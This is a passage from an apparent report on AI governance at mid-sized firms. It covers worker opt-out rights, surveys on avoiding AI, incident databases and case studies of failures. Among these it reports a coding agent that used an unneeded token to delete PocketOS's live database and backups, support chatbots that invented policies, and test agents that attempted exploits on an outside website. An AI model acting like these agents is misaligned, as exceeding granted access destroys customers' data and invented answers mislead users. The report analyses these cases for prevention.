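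The Article 22 right doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, but what counts as "really" is open to argument. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if a manager always dismisses the lowest-ranked worker, the decision may still count as automated. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so employers should check the current text.

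In some countries workers can refuse collectively. German employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that an employer didn't need the council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, where the employer couldn't see what they did. A company assistant that logs every employee's prompts is much more likely to need the council's agreement.

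Irish workers have a weaker version. Under a 2006 law, employees of firms with at least 50 staff can request formal information and consultation arrangements, but normally only if a tenth of them ask, which at Brennick means 40 people. Management then has to consult them on major changes to how they work, but can go ahead without their agreement. The AI Act leaves such duties in place, according to the European Commission's *Recital 92*.

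California has gone furthest towards an individual opt-out. *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, written by Argento, Tran-Nguyen and Kelley for the employment law firm Littler, explains the rules. From 1 January 2027, they cover hiring, allocation of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The employer must give notice beforehand, including how it will make decisions about people who opt out. It must offer at least two ways to opt out and may not retaliate against anyone who does.

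The exceptions remove much of this. Suppose Brennick opened a warehouse in California and used software to set shifts. The rules wouldn't apply at all if a manager understood the software's output, weighed it against other information and had the authority to change it. Without such a manager, Brennick could still refuse opt-outs if it used the software only to allocate work and made sure the software worked properly and didn't discriminate. Similar exceptions exist for hiring and pay but not for promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. For any of the seven decisions, though, Brennick wouldn't have to offer an opt-out if it offered an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the result.

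| Rule | In force | What the worker gets | Can the worker refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | From 2 December 2027 | Notice before the employer uses high-risk AI on her | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since 2018 | Protection from serious decisions that no person makes | Yes, with exceptions |
| German works council law | Now | A council that must agree to technology able to monitor staff | Only through the council |
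| Irish consultation law | Now | Consultation, if enough staff request it | No |
| California's rules | From 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information and an opt-out | Yes, unless the employer uses an exception |

In practice, most Californian workers will probably get a human check before or after the decision, not a way to avoid the software. That still helps, because a worker who appeals can explain that his speed dropped in March because the forklift was broken. Argento and colleagues report that Californian employers have so far received few staff requests under the state's privacy law, so workers may rarely use the new opt-out either.

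### Keeping one's work out of training data

If an employee types into a free chatbot, the supplier may train its models on the text unless the employee changes a setting. Contracts for business products commonly rule out such training by default, so the employer's choice of product usually matters more than anything the employee does.

The employer may also want to train a model itself. Suppose Brennick fine-tunes an existing model on 50,000 replies from its customer service team. Brennick probably owns the copyright in those replies, so the employees who wrote them can't object on that ground. The GDPR may help them, because replies with an employee's name attached are personal data. If Brennick justifies the training by its "legitimate interests", an employee can object, and Brennick must then leave her data out unless it has compelling reasons that override hers.

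If Brennick plans to train the model on her replies, she needs to object before training, while it can still just delete them from the training set. Afterwards it can't remove their influence from the model and may have to repeat the training without them. If the application instead looks up old replies and shows them to the model as examples, Brennick can delete hers at any time.

A draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency would have let people opt out of having their data used to train automated decision tools, apparently without exceptions. In its response to comments on the final rules, the agency wrote that the opt-out covers only significant decisions made without human involvement.

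The amended AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) makes it easier for employers to use workers' data to find and correct bias in AI systems. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The new article doesn't require workers' consent. A reasonable argument for this is that if most older or disabled workers opted out of the bias check, the employer might never discover that its software marked them down.

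### What employers offer

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many companies give staff any formal opt-out. The most closely related surveys measure other protections.

Littler (2026) surveyed 303 American executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals in March. Of these, 68% said their organisation had a formal policy on AI at work, and 41% said it limited the use of AI for certain functions or decisions. Those limits could spare a worker from an automated appraisal, but the employer, not the worker, sets them. Littler doesn't mention an opt-out for staff in its discussion of the results. Most respondents worked at large companies, with 41% at organisations of more than 10,000 people and only 17% at organisations of 101 to 1,000.

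In a dataset from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 14% of companies disclosed a policy to limit AI's negative effects on workers. Many of these policies were too vague to assess. The accompanying report contrasts a general promise to protect employees' privacy with a ban on intrusive monitoring tools, a commitment that workers and outsiders could check. The share of companies disclosing a policy was higher in Europe and much lower in Asia, at 7% of 1,279 companies according to Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers*. Company size may explain part of that gap, because half of the smaller listed firms in the sample are in Asia and smaller firms generally disclose less.

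### Who avoids AI, and why

Many workers opt out without asking anyone. About half of American employees use AI once a year at most, according to a Gallup survey reported by Fortune (2026). Some of them have no AI tools at work. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* looks at those who do, using Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees.

| Reason for not using AI, or not using it more | Non-users | Infrequent users |
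|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Habit is the most common reason non-users have for not using AI, but only by a small margin. An employer that assumed every non-user was stuck in their ways would overlook the large group worried about data, some of whom may know about a real problem. One lawyer told Fortune that she had tried AI for legal research and found that even tools built for lawyers made things up. Her firm would presumably want to know that before a colleague cited an invented case in court.

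Surveys overstate how many employees quietly avoid AI. In *Most of you are rejecting AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, which sells software that guides staff through other software. In the previous 30 days, 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand. Lichtenberg adds the 33% who hadn't used AI at all and concludes that roughly eight in ten workers are avoiding or rejecting it. But the 54% would include someone who uses AI every day and wrote one difficult email herself. The two figures also add up to 87% rather than 80%, so the groups may overlap.

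In Omni Calculator's survey, 26% of respondents had avoided or refused AI for a task without telling their manager or team, and 9% did so regularly. Most of them probably broke no rule, since few respondents had to use AI and employees don't need permission to write their own emails. Senior leaders were about twice as likely as staff without management duties to have done this (40% against 19%), perhaps because they use AI more and so have more chances to avoid it. Respondents' reasons for avoiding or limiting AI included pride in doing the work themselves (39%), distrust of its accuracy (33%) and the time it takes to fix the output (29%).

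About 10% of survey respondents had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. On a different question in the same survey, 4% reported much the same behaviour, so neither figure is precise, but some employees feel enough pressure to pretend they used AI.

Headlines about redundancies may add to that pressure. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports Gallup data in which 62% of laid-off workers did not use AI. Many employees hardly use AI anyway, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Only 1% of the laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs, and people in jobs where AI is of little use may have been laid off for other reasons. An employee who has seen only the headline may still keep her doubts to herself.

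### What silent avoidance hides

Suppose one of Brennick's twelve customer service employees notices that the model's drafts sometimes recommend bathroom lamps that aren't sealed against water. She starts writing her own replies instead. Her customers get good advice, but her eleven colleagues keep approving drafts, and nobody records the problem in the incident register. The usage figures show only that one employee has stopped using the tool. If she could openly decline to use it and say why, a developer could test the model on twenty questions about bathroom lights that afternoon.

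Counting AI use in appraisals makes this worse. If Brennick counts the drafts each employee generates, an employee who doesn't trust the tool can generate 50 a day and throw them away, and the figures will show full adoption. If it counts drafts sent unchanged, rejecting a bad draft will lower her score. That gives her a reason to approve it, which would undermine human review.

Nobody seems to have tested whether companies with a formal opt-out find faults sooner. It's plausible that they do, but this depends on workers giving reasons, and "I don't like it" won't help a developer. Brennick could put a "reject" button beside each draft with a few choices, such as wrong fact, wrong customer or wrong tone. This would also collect data on its staff, so Brennick should count rejections by topic and keep them out of appraisals.

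Letting some people keep writing by hand would also mean Brennick has staff who could take over if it ever had to switch the model off.

### Where workers can complain

Very few companies publicly describe a way for employees to complain about AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found evidence of one at 2.3% of the 2,972 companies they examined, or about 68. A quarter of the mechanisms they found were general whistleblowing channels. Far more companies must have a channel that would accept a complaint about AI, since EU law requires organisations with 50 or more employees to have internal reporting channels.

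Koivula and Koch, writing for a website about the AI Act, explain how these channels work. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The worker can also go straight to a public authority. If the company later demotes or dismisses her, it has to prove that her report wasn't the reason. She is protected even if her report was wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it. Since 2 August 2026 this protection has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, although some countries may be slow to apply it.

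This protection covers only breaches of law, so it doesn't apply to every complaint about a bad tool. An employee who reported Brennick for using banned emotion-detection software on its call-centre staff should be protected. The bathroom lamps might count as a product safety or consumer protection matter. An employee who complained that the drafts were badly written would have to rely on Brennick's goodwill.

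The Commission's AI Office now has an online complaint tool, but it covers only systems for which the Office has exclusive responsibility, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. Orrick says these include AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A complaint about a laboratory's own chat assistant could go to the AI Office, while one about the chatbot that Brennick built on the laboratory's model would normally go to a national authority.

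### The case for everyone using the same tools

Employers have good reasons to want everyone on the same system. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, though most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). At Brennick, if checking an AI draft takes two minutes and writing a reply takes six, an employee who handles 50 emails a day needs an hour and 40 minutes with drafts and five hours without them. If she opts out, her colleagues would have to cover the difference, and they may reasonably resent it.

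Uniform use may also be safer. When all replies go through one system, Brennick has one set of logs and one process to test. An employee who writes from memory can quote last year's returns policy as easily as an assistant with a faulty lookup can, but no log will show where she got it. Staff who opt out may also switch to an unapproved chatbot instead of writing replies themselves.

These arguments support a common tool more than compulsory use for every task. Brennick could require staff who use AI to use the company's assistant, but let anyone reject a draft or handle a type of email by hand if they record a reason. Developers can then fix problems that several people report, and managers can talk to anyone who rejects everything and can't say why.

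The case for uniformity is much weaker when software judges people. A manager can check a week's shifts in perhaps an hour, and a company with 400 staff fires so few people a year that it hardly needs software to choose whom to fire.

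## What do incident records show about failures at deploying firms?

Public incident databases record some of the failures that firms' precautions didn't prevent. Most of the cases were in the news first, and few happened at mid-sized firms, so the databases can't show how often such firms fail. They are more useful for learning how systems fail, because a well-documented case can show which control was missing, who noticed the problem and what damage it did.

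### How a case gets into a database

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant built the first collection by following up existing lists of cases and reading the top three pages of Google results. Editors now decide whether each submitted article or document describes a new incident, adds to one already in the database or doesn't belong there.

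*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event that allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The AI system must have played an important part, which editors judge by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They don't rule on whether every allegation is true.

The AIID will probably never include a mistake like Brennick's wrongly cancelled order of wall lights, because no newspaper will report it. If Brennick's code had blocked the cancellation, the AIID's rules would normally have excluded the event, because a near miss counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a transfer to a scammer. The AIID therefore contains few examples of controls that worked.

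The OECD's monitor relies on software for almost every step. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes a summary from three articles, and the OECD does not verify the reports.

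The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the model writes the summary when the event enters the database, so entries favour early accounts, which are often wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how a coding agent wiped the database of PocketOS, an American software start-up, in April 2026. The entry lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, but PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. In another OECD entry, the AI-written explanation classifies the event as an incident even though it describes the information as "unverified and anonymous".

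### Which failures become public

Atherton and McGregor warn that the AI Incident Database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and under-represents harm inside private organisations. For example, a faulty AI-generated summary at a wholesaler has almost no chance of appearing in it.

The law also affects which incidents become public. American hospitals generally have to tell patients when their data leaks. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case based on a notice to patients from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, where a radiology research project had reportedly used patient data in AI tools without authorisation. Courts also publish their decisions when they punish lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Retailers have no comparable duty to announce that a chatbot gave the wrong returns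 deadline, so the records overrepresent data leaks and court cases relative to ordinary wrong answers.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents enter the records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to look through local reporting there. About 64 of the 148, including some of the Kosovo cases, are a poor guide to company practice because they mostly involve deliberate misuse: scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25) and sexual images (12). Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

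The AIID is growing faster. It added 101 incidents between August and October 2025, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), and another 210 between the July 2026 cut-off and mid-November. That could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more work by editors. The OECD's monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards by early December, but incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. That share would fall if newspapers wrote more about new models. Neither database can give a failure rate, because neither counts the companies whose chatbots worked properly.

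### Do firms notice their own failures?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) tries to measure how well organisations monitor their systems after launch. From 1,365 AIID records, the study selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after launch, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other poor fits. Software then searched the incident reports for signs that the organisations had met requirements in the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the GDPR.

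The organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings revealed the other 456. In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires once a system is on the market. Of the incidents detected internally, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues call this a 17-fold gap and conclude that internal monitoring may be the most useful step a firm can take.

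That conclusion may be right, but the study is weak evidence for it. Its sources are mostly press reports, and a journalist writing about a chatbot's mistake has little reason to mention that somebody reads 50 of its conversations every morning. The problem is even clearer in the study's finding that 99.6% of incidents showed no evidence of a data protection impact assessment, because companies rarely publish these assessments. The 99.6% also appears to be a share of all 480 incidents, though the GDPR applied to only 219 of them.

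The 77.1% doesn't measure lawbreaking either, because the study applied Article 72 to every incident in the sample, though the article applies to providers of high-risk systems. A company that bought a tool could therefore be marked down for a duty that belonged to its vendor. The sample also begins four years before the EU adopted the Act, and the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

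A more basic flaw in the 17-fold gap is that the study used how an incident came to light both to judge whether the organisation had complied with Article 72 and to divide the cases into two groups. The software that judged compliance also looked for monitoring keywords. If Brennick and a competitor had identical alarms on their chatbots, Brennick's alarm might catch a fault first, while a customer might notice the competitor's fault an hour before the alarm did. Brennick would then get credit for monitoring because its own alarm caught the fault, and its case would count as evidence that firms that notice their own failures have better monitoring.

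The circularity is only partial, because three of the 24 internally detected incidents did not meet the Article 72 test. Mumtaz and colleagues also cite a similar, smaller gap under NIST's framework as support. But 45 incidents showed continuous monitoring under that framework, the same number that passed the Article 72 test, so the two measures probably rely on much of the same evidence. A statistical test in the paper shows that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but it can't correct for a flaw in how the study defined its groups.

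Selection could also explain why outsiders detected 95% of the incidents. Suppose companies have 10,000 failures and detect 9,000 of them before outsiders do. If one in 300 of those becomes public, along with half of the 1,000 that outsiders detect first, the public record will contain 30 failures detected by companies and 500 detected by outsiders. Outsiders would then have detected 94% of the failures on the public record, but only 10% of all failures.

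Evidence from inside companies suggests that something like this happens. In the study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, automated monitors reported most of the incidents. Cloud companies probably monitor their systems better than most firms, and many of their incidents are technical faults that alarms easily detect. Even so, the gap is too large for the AIID's 5% to be a good estimate of how often firms in general notice their own failures.

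Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the internally detected group is small and that the AIID probably misses incidents that companies resolve privately. They did not compare their automated coding with expert judgement, which they leave to future work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers on AIID reports, though for a different set of categories.

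### What happened after the failures

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied published responses instead of monitoring. The study used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, a separate collection of AI incidents and controversies. GPT-5-mini listed the responses described in each article and sorted them into 32 types. It found responses in 6,902 articles, of which 6,893 were included in the final classification.

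Investigations were the most common response, appearing in 2,250 entries, or about a third. Formal or public reporting came next, with 2,163. Courts or law enforcement acted in 1,635. Between a fifth and a quarter of entries, depending on the database, recorded restrictions on a system or its use. Only 288 entries recorded a denial or a similar defensive response, but a company that stays silent rarely generates an article, so the real number is probably higher.

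These figures include responses by regulators, courts and other outsiders as well as the company responsible. They also depend heavily on when the journalist wrote the report. For the AIID, the researchers used the first report attached to each incident, which may predate any repair. 5% of AIID entries and 35% of OECD monitor entries had no reported response, and it seems unlikely that companies in one database were seven times as likely to do nothing. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one database.

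The sorting seems reasonable but imprecise. In a check of 100 articles, a second model rated 86.7% of the extracted statements as faithful to the article. Two people who labelled 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81, although their overall agreement was substantial by the usual statistical standard.

The study can't show whether any response worked, because it counts promises alongside completed actions and doesn't track whether the same failure happened again. For example, the technology site CNET issued corrections to more than half of its AI-written stories and told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future studies measure recurrence, recovery time and how long the harm lasted. For now, individual cases are better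 evidence of whether a response worked.

### Chatbots that invented a policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching computers logged them out. When one of them emailed customer support, a language model replied under the name "Sam". It said the logouts were expected because a subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy.

Other users read about the exchange online, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. A co-founder apologised, explained that a change to login security had probably caused the problem, and said the company had refunded the user. Cursor also began labelling AI replies to support emails. Anysphere, which makes Cursor and was still a small start-up, never published the number of cancellations.

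Cursor had no control that stopped Sam from answering questions about company policy without a supporting document. It could have made Sam pass such questions to a person. That would have been especially useful here because the real fault was in the login system, and no policy document would have mentioned it. The label is a good idea, but it only warns customers that an answer may be wrong.

A similar mistake had led to a legal dispute a year earlier, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this. An employee admitted that the chatbot had been misleading and said the airline would update it, but Air Canada refused the refund.

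In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. As Popchanovska and colleagues recount, Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was legally distinct from the company and answerable for what it told customers, but the tribunal disagreed. The tribunal also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A test comparing the chatbot's answers with the published policy might have caught the error. Air Canada also mishandled the complaint, because it could have settled a small claim when its own employee admitted the mistake. Instead, the case set a precedent that lawyers now cite against other companies.

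Air Canada is a very large company, but the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page lists a firm closer to Brennick's size, a BMW dealership in Toronto whose chatbot reportedly made a customer a mistaken offer to buy back a vehicle. Like the American dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar, the Toronto dealership apparently had a chatbot that could make offers on its behalf.

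### An agent that deleted a database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of a system for testing changes), according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent encountered mismatched login credentials, found an access token elsewhere, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database and the recent backups.

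An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. PocketOS noticed because its service stopped working, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The harm extended well beyond PocketOS, because its customers were rental companies that needed the software to run their businesses.

Accounts differ on why the agent had so much access. The Verge reports that PocketOS hadn't realised what the token allowed. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system, and Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, also says the agent had live access. Prevention depends on the cause, because a company that grants too much access can change a setting, but one that has forgotten what an old token does needs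 to search for such tokens before an agent finds one.

Some details come from the agent's own explanation, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published. According to Jacobs, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had skipped verification. The Verge rightly recommends caution, since a model's account of its own actions can be wrong. The main faults are clear without that account. The token gave the agent permissions it didn't need for the task, and Railway's system let a single request delete both the data and its backups.

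No alarm could have prevented PocketOS's agent from deleting the live database, because nobody can read a message and intervene in nine seconds. PocketOS needed either a token that couldn't delete the database or a person's approval before the deletion. A backup under a separate account could have made the outage much shorter.

A case from October 2026 shows that even specialists can fail to isolate a test from the outside world. According to the AIID, Trajectory Labs, which tests the safety of AI models, was running an evaluation in which agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI had not approved the exploit attempts and had received no warning. A test environment with no access to outside websites would have protected Epoch AI whatever the agents tried.

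### A recruitment chatbot left open

Many McDonald's restaurants use McHire, a recruitment platform with a chatbot called Olivia that collects applicants' details and helps arrange interviews. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found a staff login page and got in by entering "123456" as both the username and the password. They could then open other applicants' chats and contact details by changing a number in a request.

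According to the AIID entry, the flaw reportedly exposed the data of 64 million applicants. That is roughly the number of records the researchers could have reached, though they opened only a handful. Paradox.ai, the company that built the chatbot, said nobody else had used the flaw to see applicants' data. It fixed the problem within about a day of the researchers' report and said it would start paying people who reported such flaws. It also admitted it should have shut down the old test account years earlier.

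The fault in this case was in the password and the code that fetched applicants' records, not in the model, so even thousands of hostile prompts might not have exposed it. McDonald's is far from mid-sized, but any company that buys a recruitment chatbot takes the same risk. Before signing, it can ask the vendor for a recent independent security test. It can also require the vendor to delete old applications, which limits how much a later mistake can expose.

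A similar failure affected Catholic Health, a large hospital group in New York State. Its supplier Serviceaide, which sells AI agents for office support, left a database of medical records, insurance details and login credentials open to the internet for about seven weeks in autumn 2024. According to the AIID, 483,000 patients were affected. Serviceaide discovered the exposure that November but didn't notify regulators until the following May, and patients spent about half a year unaware of the risk. There was no confirmed misuse, and the company offered patients free credit monitoring.

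### Documents that nobody checked

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or break other rules. The department had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to publications that didn't exist, including a book supposedly by one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

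Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but the department had paid for evidence as well as conclusions. Somebody at Deloitte should have opened each reference before delivery, and a spot check by the department might also have caught the errors. Deloitte is one of the largest professional services firms in the world, so a lack of staff can't explain the failure.

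Two law firms made the same mistake in California that year. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI research tools to write an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, a much larger international firm, which put its contents into a brief against the insurer State Farm. Neither firm checked the citations. The retired judge handling that part of the case looked up the cited decisions because the arguments interested him, and found that some didn't exist. When he queried the errors, the lawyers filed a revised brief that still contained false citations. He struck out the briefs and ordered the firms to pay US$31,000 to the other side.

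Handing over the outline made the error easier to miss. The recipients didn't know AI had helped write it and may have assumed its author had checked the cases. A rule that the sender must mark unverified references would have taken almost no effort to follow. Brennick could use the same rule when one employee passes an AI summary of a shipping contract to another.

Remedies in these legal cases mostly fall on individuals. In a Utah case, the court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side's legal fees, refund his client and donate US$1,000 to a legal charity. His firm dismissed the law clerk who had drafted the filing. Popchanovska and colleagues found no reported firm-level change in any of the five records of invented citations they examined. Dismissing a clerk doesn't stop the next one from making the same mistake, although some firms may have changed their procedures without reporting it.

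### Which control failed, and whose was it?

The table sorts the main cases by the control whose absence mattered most. Several cases belong in more than one category.

| Main failed control | Case | Size of deploying firm | Deploying firm's part | Supplier's part | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cursor's support bot | Small | Let the bot answer policy questions without a source | Model invented a rule | Customers |
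| Testing, then response | Air Canada's chatbot | Large | Didn't make sure answers matched its policy; refused a refund | Not established | Customer |
| Access | PocketOS's coding agent | Small | Left a powerful token within the agent's reach | Railway let one request delete data and backups; the agent deleted them without checking | The firm |
| Access | McDonald's recruitment chatbot | Large | Relied on the vendor's security | Weak password and exposed records | Security researchers |
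| Access, then response | Catholic Health's data | Large | Relied on the vendor's security | Open database and late notice | The vendor |
| Review | Deloitte's report | Large | Delivered references that nobody had checked | Model invented references | Academic |
| Review | California legal brief | One large, one smaller | Filed cases that nobody had looked up | Research tools invented cases | Judge |

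The table has no row for detection, but detection was weak in at least five of the seven cases, where an outsider spotted the problem first. This is partly the selection effect again, since cases that firms catch early rarely become public. Detection also mattered more in some cases than in others. Deloitte had weeks to check its references, whereas PocketOS noticed its failure almost at once and was still too late.

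Blame is easiest to assign where the fault had nothing to do with a model. Paradox chose the password and Serviceaide ran the open database, and their customers could not have fixed these faults themselves. Blame is harder to assign when a model invents text. The model produced the false references, but suppliers warn users that this can happen, so a firm that sends out the text unchecked is responsible. In the PocketOS case, both the firm and its cloud provider could have prevented the loss of the backups.

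The AIID's labels don't always separate developers from deployers. Its page for enterprise systems lists McDonald's as both in the McHire case, although Paradox built the chatbot. In another entry, the Pizza Hut franchisee Chaac Pizza Northeast alleges in a lawsuit that Dragontail, a system for managing kitchens and deliveries, contributed to delays and US$100 million in losses. Dragontail belongs to Pizza Hut's parent company, so the franchisee had limited control over it. The claim is unproven and doesn't concern a frontier model, but franchisees may have similarly limited control over any AI system that their franchisor chooses.

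None of the firms in the table is clearly mid-sized. The small ones are software start-ups that customers discuss online, and the large ones are household names or work for public bodies. A company like Brennick is more likely to have a failure that one customer notices and nobody reports, so these cases are more useful for deciding which controls to check than for predicting its most common failures.

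## Why are working controls rarer than policies?

In IANS's survey, 66% of companies had a stand-alone AI policy, but only 16% attacked their own AI systems to look for faults. Mid-sized firms may lack the specialists and money for controls, depend too much on suppliers, or gain too little from the effort. It may also be unclear who in the firm should do the work. There is too little evidence on AI alone to test these explanations, but DSIT publishes figures on general cyber security by company size.

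| Cyber security practice | Medium firms (50–249 staff) | Large firms (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Data backups | 95% | 90% |
| Two-factor authentication for at least some access | 79% | 90% |
| Formal policy covering cyber risks | 75% | 89% |
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | 54% | 84% |
| Formal review of immediate suppliers' risks | 30% | 48% |
| External cyber security provider | 70% | 42% |

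Some controls are more common than policies. Among British businesses of all sizes, 81% have up-to-date malware protection but only 36% have a formal policy. Malware protection, backups and two-factor authentication come as finished products that a firm buys or switches on. Fewer firms train staff or review suppliers, which take somebody's time every year.

Most AI controls still take work specific to each firm. Brennick can adapt a template AI policy in an afternoon, but it can't buy a test set that contains its own returns policy, or a refund limit that suits its customers.

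### Specialists and money

The official figures support this explanation. Among medium firms, training is 21 percentage points less common than a formal policy. The gap is only five points among large firms, which have more people to turn a policy into regular work.

*Good governance translates midmarket AI momentum into returns*, a Grant Thornton survey of American companies, compares mid-market firms (revenue of $100 million to $1 billion) with larger ones. Among mid-market firms, 21% called AI risk and cyber security underfunded, compared with 11% in the next band up ($1.1 billion to $5 billion). But only 29% named workforce skill gaps as a main obstacle to AI, compared with 46% in the next band. Mid-market firms were also more than twice as likely to still be running pilots, so some may not yet know which skills they lack.

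TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, is an example of a firm that does have specialists. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an in-house AI team at its British business built a staff assistant that answers questions from company documents and code. The business decided against using outside integrators and product vendors. Company employees co-wrote the paper, which gives no headcount, so TVS may not be mid-sized.

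The team compared ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, with the systems the company already had for information security, quality, and health and safety. It marked AI risks, monitoring and continuous improvement for further work, but not leadership, policy, roles or training. A company that already has a security policy and a training programme can extend them to AI with fairly little work, but it has to build AI monitoring from scratch.

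TVS's monitoring system started with what was easy to count: prompts, users, response times and messages per session. Between March and June 2025 it could show which departments used the assistant most, but none of the published measures shows how often an answer was wrong. The team saw these measures as a starting point for others on performance and safety. In interviews with 24 people in the IT department, 13 said the answers lacked technical detail, which the usage figures couldn't show.

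This is one company at an early stage, and a wrong answer from an internal assistant is less serious than a wrong refund. But even with an AI team, TVS did not measure errors first. A manager who paid for the assistant is also likely to ask for a count of prompts.

### Dependence on suppliers

Medium firms rely on outside providers for security much more than large firms do, and check them less. At least 40% of medium firms have an external security provider but don't review their immediate suppliers, even assuming that every firm that does review them has a provider. Using a provider is often sensible, since it can watch a network overnight and Brennick's nine IT staff can't. But a provider hired to manage firewalls and laptops may never look at the order agent unless the contract mentions it.

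Even a careful customer may not be able to find out much about an AI service. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe AI services as chains of companies in which each may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". Smaller customers usually get standard-form contracts, so Brennick cannot negotiate for a laboratory's unpublished test results.

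*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a warning may not reach the firm that uses a system. The supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also appear only when products from different companies are combined. For example, a new model version might ask fewer questions before it acts, and in the same month a software vendor might start including customers' old orders in search results. Either change alone would be harmless, but together they could make Brennick's agent cancel the wrong order.

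Both papers base their arguments on how AI supply chains work and don't measure how often those chains cause harm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which.

Dependence on vendors also can't explain why controls are missing from a firm's own software. Brennick's code carries out every refund, so Brennick can log and limit refunds without asking anyone. IBM found similar rates of AI security incidents in open-source models and in those supplied by outside vendors. If dependence were the main problem, companies running open models should have had lower rates, unless the two groups differed in other ways. IBM traces many of the incidents to familiar weaknesses such as badly configured cloud services.

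### Weak incentives

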